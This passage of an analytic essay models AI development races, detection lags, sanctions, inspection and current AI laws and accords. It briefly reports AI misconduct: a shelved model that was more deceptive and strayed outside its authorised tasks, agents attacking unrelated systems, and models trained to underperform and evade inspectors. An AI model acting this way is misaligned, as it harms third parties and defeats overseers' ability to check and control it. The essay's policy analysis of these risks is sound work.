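With a constant hazard, the paper's formula for the payoff from cheating simplifies to

B(L) = 1/k − e^(−kL) × (1/k − 1/m),

where k = r − α + βg + h and m = r − α + β + h. The firm would get 1/k if its rival never noticed and 1/m if its rival noticed at once.

Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and h = 0.8. Then P = 1/2.5 = 0.4, k = 2.3 and m = 2.8. Cheating is worth 0.435 if nobody ever notices and 0.357 if the rival notices immediately. Pacing lies between the two, so the lag decides. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives

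e^(−2.3L) = (0.4348 − 0.4)/(0.4348 − 0.3571) = 0.448,

and so L = 0.35. If a breach stays hidden for longer than that, each firm would rather cheat, and permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium.

| Hazard above the threshold, h | Speed of the threshold, g | Longest lag that restraint survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

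Safety research that cuts the hazard from 0.8 to 0.6 shortens the tolerable detection lag by three quarters, because it makes cheating less dangerous and weakens the punishment, which in this model is the race that follows. Research that makes the threshold rise faster lengthens the lag. With a technique that did both, as in the last row, firms would still need much faster detection than before.

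At g = 0.5, the detection lag matters only in the middle region from the previous section, where the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below that range, no detection is fast enough to sustain restraint, and above it, restraint can last however long the lag is.

These lags don't translate directly into calendar time. If one unit were a year, the first three would be about four months, one month and seven months, but a discount rate of 3 a year is far too high for a real company. A more patient company is easier to deter, because the punishment comes later than the gain. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the first lag from 0.35 to 0.82.

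The model assumes that hidden capabilities create no danger until the firm deploys them, but a real company could lose control of a system it was using only internally. Fast detection makes restraint possible in the model but does not guarantee it, because there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race, whatever the detection lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside the companies. Firms could gain from agreeing to this in advance, because their rivals would also lose the chance to cheat unseen.

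A much simpler model shows the same connection between danger and detection. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that gets there first receives A and the other B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival wins with probability x, which is below a half. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

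(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, so that the left side is 1.6. With c = 2, a country expects 6 if both are cautious and 5.6 if it alone accelerates, so caution can last. If safety research lowers c to 1, accelerating alone brings 6.6. Both countries then accelerate and end up with 5 each, less than the 6 they expected from caution before the research.

A threat to retaliate can restore caution when the countries choose repeatedly, but only if AGI doesn't arrive first. If the countries get no benefit before AGI arrives, the paper's formulas imply that a country gains by cheating when the chance of AGI arriving before its rival responds is above c/1.6, or 62.5% for c = 1. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving each month, the rival would have about 19 months to respond with c = 1, but only about seven with c = 0.5.

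### Knowing that a rival has stopped

Verification also has to reassure developers that their rivals are holding back too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each permanently stop developing. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends when both have stopped. Each firm learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped.

If firms see each other's decisions immediately, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, they always stop by a definite point. A firm that reaches that point can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If detection is slow, there can also be an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

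An illustrative example shows why. It uses the same profit growth and discount rates as above, with a hazard of 2.5 while either firm is still developing. Stopping together is worth 0.333 to each firm, while racing forever is worth 0.222. But a firm that stops first loses ground, and the danger continues, until its rival notices. If the rival takes 0.5 units of time to notice on average, stopping first is worth only 0.196, so neither firm wants to do it. If the average delay is 0.1, stopping first is worth 0.263, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

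The threshold in this example is an average delay of 0.25. If cheaper safety lowers the hazard from 2.5 to 2.2, the threshold falls to 0.2, so the firms again need to get news sooner.

Distrust can also keep firms from stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop racing. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. At high levels, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

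Faster detection doesn't always help at intermediate levels of trust. It reduces what a firm loses by waiting, so each firm may prefer to see the other stop before it stops itself. Improving detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a further improvement restores it. An agreement with a fixed date on which inspectors confirm that both firms have stopped would reduce the advantage of stopping second.

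### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Detecting cheating usually requires developers to reveal something about their capabilities, and that information may affect the race. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states with different research capabilities. Each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces its performance by one unit. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works without disaster.

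Learning a rival's capability can make states more or less careful, depending on how close their capabilities are. If they are far apart, the leader can be careful without losing its lead, and the laggard has little to gain from skipping precautions. If they are close, each may give up a lot of safety for a small advantage.

The contrast is sharpest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. If a state gets only a tenth of the prize's value when its rival wins safely, the paper's formulas give the following results.

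| Capabilities of the two states | Winner's safety if each knows only its own capability | Winner's safety if both capabilities are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 26% | 0% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 47% | 89% |

When luck can make the better performer lose, a small edge is worth less, so evenly matched states have less reason to sacrifice safety for it. In the paper's main simulation, public information is more dangerous than secrecy in highly decisive races and safer in less decisive ones. The ranking changes at the point where giving up ten percentage points of safety multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 1.8.

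Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four. Better information might have prevented that race. But when the Soviets launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was closely matched and sped up a programme it had treated as a low priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases illustrate it but don't test it.

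The players in the two models can use information differently, which is why this result seems to contradict the finding that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can punish a breach. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses once, no agreement limits its choice, and it can use what it learns only to compete better.

Transparency therefore needs to be paired with a binding rule when rivals are close and a small lead is likely to decide the race. Otherwise, publishing exact capabilities could intensify the race, because a company that learns its rival is level with it may respond by cutting safety or speeding up. The rule makes that response unlawful, and the published information helps inspectors enforce it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that disclosure is more useful early in development, when progress is still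 uncertain.

Inspectors could also reveal less, reporting only that every company is within the limit. This would reassure rivals without revealing who is ahead, but it would work less well if companies' public products already showed how close they were.

### Sanctions, rewards and promises

Rivals can sometimes enforce restraint themselves. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds punishments and rewards to the short race from an earlier section. In that race, developers cut corners against their common interest when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%.

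A safe developer can now slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge, but doing so slows it down too. Strong punishment can work even if both lose the same amount of speed. By the paper's formula, a loss of 0.75 steps per round, half an unsafe developer's speed, lowers the 78% boundary to 67%, and a loss of 1.125 steps lowers it to 56%. If the punishment stops both developers completely, the boundary falls to 33% and the conflict between private and common interest disappears.

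Fines on current income do much less. The developers' results hardly change if inspectors sometimes catch unsafe developers and take everything they earned in that round. Even if an unsafe developer lost the entire market in every round, the loss would be under 3% of the final prize. To deter cheating, a penalty has to affect a developer's speed or its claim to the prize.

Strong punishment at little loss to the punisher also suppresses fast work when the chance of a setback is below 33%, where, in the model, speed is worth the risk. Rewards don't discourage fast work at low risk, and they can lower the boundary to 44% if safe developers help each other go faster and the receiver gains twice what the giver loses. But a developer does best by accepting help and giving none, so those who give rewards remain rare. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when the size of the risk is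 unknown, and that punishment is stronger when the risk is known to be high. Their advice leaves out harm to the public, which would strengthen the case for punishment.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a system that doesn't require anyone to know the risk. Before the race starts, two developers can agree to work safely, and the agreement holds only if both sign. Anyone who signs and then works unsafely faces a sanction from the other developer or an outside institution, while those who refuse to sign may do as they like.

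When the risk is low, most developers in the model refuse to sign a safety agreement and work fast. At intermediate risk, most sign, comply and punish signatories who don't. They work unsafely whenever the other side refuses to sign, so refusing brings no advantage. If sanctions do little harm to violators relative to the burden on those who impose them, some developers sign and then cheat.

Suppose each developer in the two-developer race promises to keep to a capability of 0.25 if the other does, and both race freely otherwise. At S = 1, a developer that refuses gets 0.184 instead of 0.303, so both should sign. But a developer that signs and secretly cheats still gains 6%. A conditional promise can therefore bring developers into an agreement without outside pressure, but keeping them to it still requires detection and a penalty.

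Freedom to refuse the agreement is also harder to defend if a disaster would harm everyone, because a developer that stays out endangers people who never accepted the risk. In Han and colleagues' model, a setback ruins only the developer who took the risk.

### Paying inspectors to look

Inspectors respond to incentives too. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies regulatory markets, an idea from Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. The government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet them. Competition among the regulators is supposed to encourage them to invent better tests.

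In the model, a regulator can pay 1 for high-quality tools that catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or pay nothing and catch nobody. Companies see which it has chosen before they decide how safely to work. In the cases that matter most, they work safely only if the regulator has bought the tools.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails because good regulation removes the offences that earn the bounty. A diligent regulator faces only safe companies, so it collects nothing and loses the 1 unit it spent on tools, while a lazy regulator breaks even. In the long run, regulators stop investing and companies stay unsafe.

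Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives", in which every regulator receives a payment but the government takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. With a payment of 1.2, a diligent regulator whose companies work safely keeps 0.2 after paying for its tools, while a lazy one loses the payment and gets nothing.

If a lazy regulator catches nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of diligence. But this works because companies respond to good regulation. If they stay unsafe anyway, a diligent regulator often loses its payment too, because it has to catch both competing companies to keep the money. That happens 36% of the time, so the payment would have to be about 2.8 to make diligence worthwhile. Payments that large also keep regulators strict where the risk is low.

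In Bova and colleagues' example, companies come closest to doing what is best for them as a group when the detection rate is about 60%. A much higher rate, like overly strong punishment, would also deter fast work when the risk is low. The 60% figure leaves out harm to outsiders, and Bova and colleagues say that large outside harms would justify putting risk reduction first.

The larger difficulty is that the government has to find out what the regulators missed. If it could do this easily, it might not need the regulators. It could re-inspect a random sample of companies more thoroughly, but if the first sign of a missed danger is a catastrophe, taking back a payment is useless. Bova and colleagues accept that regulatory markets need a government with strong monitoring abilities of its own.

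Some plans give inspectors weaker incentives than either scheme. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises US proposals under which AI developers would typically choose and pay the private bodies that certify them. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five such bodies, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. A certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose customers if it is strict.

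### What inspectors can check

Physical things are the easiest to verify. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which leave purchase records, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. An inspector with access to a company's data centres can compare the number of chips with the number declared and examine logs of how the chips have been used. It is much harder to verify what a company has learned, what it intends, or how well its safety work is going.

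| What a rule restricts | What inspectors can examine | What they could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total computing power | Chip purchases, electricity use, data centres | Rented, foreign or undeclared computing power |
| Large training runs | Logs, and long use of many chips together | Runs split into parts or disguised as customer service |
| Use of new models in research | Access records and interviews with staff | Informal use, or work recorded under another name |
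| Capability | Tests of released and internal models | Models the company hides or trains to underperform |
| Safety effort | Budgets, staff and computing shares | Whether the work makes systems any safer |

Limits on shares of computing power are harder to check than a full pause, partly because the same experiment may serve both safety and capability research.

The stricter such a limit is, the more precisely inspectors have to measure computing power. In Gan's model, a lab's speed rises with the square root of the computing power it uses for capability research. If the limit is 7.7%, a lab that secretly uses another 1% of its computing power for this research goes about 6% faster. If the limit is 0.06%, the best common limit in that model, the same hidden 1% makes the lab more than four times as fast. An inspector could easily mistake 1% for an accounting error. The large fall in risk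 that Gan finds under the 0.06% limit therefore assumes extremely accurate inspection as well as general compliance.

Frequent inspection matters as much as thorough inspection. If a monthly visit has a 20% chance of uncovering a hidden project, inspectors have a 74% chance of finding it within six months, but the average wait is five months. That may be enough to deter a company that fears a large fine, but it would not stop a company from breaking a 14-day waiting period, which would be over before the next visit. Short waiting periods need continuous records that the company can't alter, so that inspectors can at least prove a breach afterwards.

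Audits can reveal things that chip counts can't, especially if auditors work inside the company and can talk to staff in private. METR made a modest start in May 2026 by publishing a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies were using internally. Fudenberg and Koh cite it as evidence of the gap between public and private capabilities. But a pilot that depends on companies' cooperation is much weaker than a legal right to enter, copy records and question employees.

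Even inspectors with full access can miss a better training method, because a researcher can carry it in their head and a company can develop it with small experiments that look like ordinary work. Such a method lets a developer train a more capable model without exceeding a compute limit. Tests can reveal that a model has become more capable, but only if inspectors know that the model exists. Risk is even harder to measure, so a developer could exceed a risk cap without anyone being able to prove it.

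International agreements are harder to enforce because a government can make its own companies admit inspectors but can't make a foreign rival do so. Satellite images and trade records may reveal a large data centre abroad, but not which model it is training. Abraham and colleagues argue that even countries that both want to slow down need a way to verify each other's commitments. Until they have one, limits on large, visible quantities of computing power are more realistic than limits on research shares or internal capabilities. These limits would have to allow for whatever a rival could do with computing power that inspectors can't see.

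## What AI rules and proposals actually fix

Most of the main American and European AI rules as of December 2026 require developers to assess the danger, write down how they will manage it and report what goes wrong. None of them limits how capable a system may be or how fast developers may advance. Rules that depend on an acceptable level of risk usually let the developer choose that level.

### The EU, California and New York

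The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 calculations carries that risk. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties cover the developer's effort and process, and the Act sets no probability of disaster above which a model is illegal.

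The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories must define risk tiers, decide which they consider acceptable, leave a safety margin and hold a model back if its risk is too high. The code therefore caps risk, but each developer sets its own cap. The European Commission can object that a developer's criteria are too loose, but it has no official number to compare them with.

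California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The law mostly requires companies to disclose information and keep their published promises, and it sets no limit on how likely such a catastrophe may be.

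The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a vague risk cap by banning the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | European Commission; under the code, often outside evaluators too | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model |
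| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American fines are tiny for the largest companies. A company with $50 billion of annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion, but even that may be less than the company would gain by skipping a required test. In Gan's race model, a month's head start improves a lab's chance of winning, which raises its expected payoff by 2.5%. That would be $35 billion for a company worth $1.4 trillion, roughly the valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns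 day of accelerating ambition*). The 2.5% depends on Gan's assumptions, but even a tenth of that gain would exceed the fine. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

If safety became easier to achieve, these laws would do little to stop developers from using the gain to build more capable systems. The testing duties set a minimum level of effort, so developers could offset part of the safety gain, or all of it in the least favourable theoretical models. The EU AI Act requires testing methods that reflect the state of the art, so the required effort rises automatically as methods improve, but developers still decide how much risk to accept.

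### Limits that companies set themselves

The laws let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company's own thresholds matter a great deal. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to stay more protective than that rival, but the least careful competitor could still lead everyone else to loosen their limits.

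A company's own standard can still stop a release, as OpenAI's did when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

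This standard worked like a risk cap. As long as it stays fixed, making safety easier to achieve leads to faster releases at about the same risk. But OpenAI both set the standard and decided that the model had not met it. It could also lower the standard later, just as the lab in the one-developer model accepts more risk when safety becomes easier to achieve.

A law like SB 53 could make such limits firmer, because a company that breaks its published framework breaks the law. The two-developer race shows why a developer might want a firmer limit. Suppose S = 1 and one developer can irrevocably fix its capability before its rival chooses. Its best choice is then 0.24 instead of 0.5, and the rival responds by slowing to 0.38. The chance of survival rises from 37% to 54%. The first developer's expected payoff rises by 12%, even though it is less likely to win.

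But the promise only works if the developer can't take it back. Under SB 53, a company may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The timing of the promise matters too. If both developers fix their capability at the same time, each chooses 0.5 and survival stays at 37%. If S doubles before the promise, the first developer will promise 0.47 instead of 0.24, the rival will also double its capability, and survival will again be 54%.

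### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk of cyberattacks and of biological or chemical weapons.
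2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and talked of naming about ten people to oversee it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

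A federal task force met the six companies in the accord on 3 December to set deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Anyone can now see whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but a company that misses the date risks only embarrassment. Because the companies hire the auditors themselves, LawAI's worry about developers paying their own auditors also applies here.

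### Would the accord slow the race?

Gan argues that it would not. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%. Together they make 8.25%, which is the hurdle of 0.083 from earlier sections. Audits don't change any of the four numbers, so each lab gains as much from speed as before.

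The accord could still lower risk by getting labs to do more or better safety work. The labs would then cancel roughly a quarter to a third of that reduction by going faster, as they did under the effort floor. Writing the four layers into law, which the accord mentions as a possibility, would make them compulsory, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

This argument is persuasive about the incentive to race, but it leaves out several ways audits could matter. In Gan's analysis, labs choose a research speed once, and no audit can stop them. A real auditor might find a fault serious enough to delay a release, especially if the board insisted on a repair first. The accord would then work more like a risk cap. But the accord only requires companies to fix the problems they find, and doesn't clearly require them to hold back the model in the meantime.

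Audits might also correct a company's beliefs. Gan assumes that companies know how dangerous their research is. If they thought the hazard was half its true size, then by Gan's formulas they would put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, and the true risk would be 81%. If audits convinced them of the real danger, they would cut that share back to 50%, and the risk would fall to 75%. The effect is modest, and audits could raise the risk if auditors reassured companies that had been too worried.

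Gan's hazard also covers only misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, while the accord's first layer covers misuse too. A control that stops criminals from using an AI system to make a biological weapon could be valuable even if it had no effect on the race. Gan says the model doesn't measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

The outside auditors could be most useful if a government later limited the pace of AI development, because they would already know the companies and their systems. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results, so rivals would learn little about each other from it. It therefore does not yet shorten the detection lag that makes mutual restraint difficult.

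### Federal proposals and the Paris Call

Other American measures also set no limit. A 2026 executive order directs agencies to create a process through which developers may submit a frontier model for government review 30 days before its public release (Ferraro, 2026, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*). Ferraro's law firm, Crowell & Moring, considers this the government's most far-reaching move into the AI market so far. The firm contrasts it with President Biden's 2023 order, which required some developers to report large training runs and share their safety tests but didn't encourage them to hand over the models themselves.

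The order's review is voluntary, so developers can refuse it without penalty. If every company took part, the review would delay each model's public release by up to 30 days, but companies could continue internal research at full speed. The order sets neither a level of risk nor a pace of development, so making safety easier to achieve would have almost the same effect with the order as without it.

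A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model, but only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, but the company said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

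The court test would act as a very high risk cap. A model with a 1% chance each month of causing a catastrophe might not count as an imminent danger, yet over a year that chance adds up to 11%. If safety became easier to achieve, developers below the court's threshold could respond by taking more risk until they approached it. The government would also need enough evidence to persuade a judge, which would be hard when expert estimates of the danger differ so widely.

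The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is broader but looser. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They did not agree on deadlines or a common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts might help developers avoid each other's mistakes, but nothing in the Call stops them from using safer methods to develop AI faster.

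### The calls to pace the frontier

In his September essay, Amodei asks for something closer to a limit. He considers it urgent because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

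The plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic has promised to do this whether or not others follow. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step makes a limit on pace easier to check but does not set one.

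The second step's effect when safety becomes easier to achieve would depend on how lawmakers write it. Amodei defines pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe, and better safety research shortens that time. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the later danger by 94%. If the research became twice as productive, six months would achieve the same cut. A rule that required adequate time would then let developers go faster and leave the risk unchanged, as a risk cap would. A rule that still required the full year would cut the danger by more than 99%.

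Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the call for pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Some critics replied that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. Others have long argued that a company or country that slows down will be overtaken.

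Other critics consider pacing too weak. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing but said the situation requires practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning. Such a ban is a capability limit. If it held, cheaper safety measures could not lead developers to exceed the limit, though they could still race below it.

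The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that would apply the idea through computing thresholds, which inspectors could check by counting chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty covers any cluster of computers with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. At typical efficiency, 16 of these chips would need about 50 years to do the 10^25 calculations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A technical body would track chips, evaluate models and update the thresholds, which would have to change as algorithms improved.

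The treaty's enforcement depends on cooperation between rivals. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections by unanimous consensus. Read literally, this lets each country veto an inspection of itself. The models predict that if the limits held, the whole benefit of making safety easier to achieve would go to lower risk. But neither country has adopted the treaty, and each advance in safety would strengthen the case for loosening its limits.

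### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The main obstacle is antitrust law. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the most harmful kinds, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. A pact to slow AI research risks being treated as one of the most harmful kinds because it resembles an agreement to limit output.

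Safety is a weak defence for agreements that restrict competition. In 1978 an American society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. The safety argument for a private pacing agreement between AI developers is very similar.

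Agreements about the pace of research have also led to antitrust cases. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. European law explicitly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would say their case is different because they were holding back technology that endangered the public, while the carmakers held back technology that protected it. A court might accept that distinction, but a company that relied on it would be taking a large legal risk.

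Joint work on safety standards is easier to defend. Gan notes that US guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards work. But the signatories of the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and a law firm cited by Gan warns that even this may raise antitrust concerns. The president's signature may not protect them, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies accused of fixing prices could not escape liability just because officials had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it.

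The legal risk weakens the favourable results for common limits. No court would enforce a secret or informal agreement to slow down, so the only penalty for breaking it would be retaliation by rivals. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace themselves without any agreement, by watching and responding to each other. Antitrust law generally allows a company to respond independently to its rivals' actions, but the response is harder to call independent once the companies have discussed their plans or arranged to exchange confidential progress reports.

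A limit set by law avoids most of this problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. US law also generally protects companies that lobby together for such a law. An antitrust exemption is the other option, but companies could abuse a broad one to fix prices or keep out newcomers. Following Gan's distinction, a narrow exemption would cover agreements on pace but not on prices, though Gan warns that the model does not prove an exemption harmless.

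Competition policy could also reduce the pressure to race without any agreement on pace. In Gan's model, the risk in the race would fall from 75% to 49% if a head start improved a lab's odds only half as much, for example because customers could easily switch to an AI system released later. That is almost as low as the 47% under the best common limit with at most a year of delay. An antitrust authority might therefore make the race safer by stopping leading companies from locking in their customers, although Gan also finds that adding competitors makes it more dangerous.
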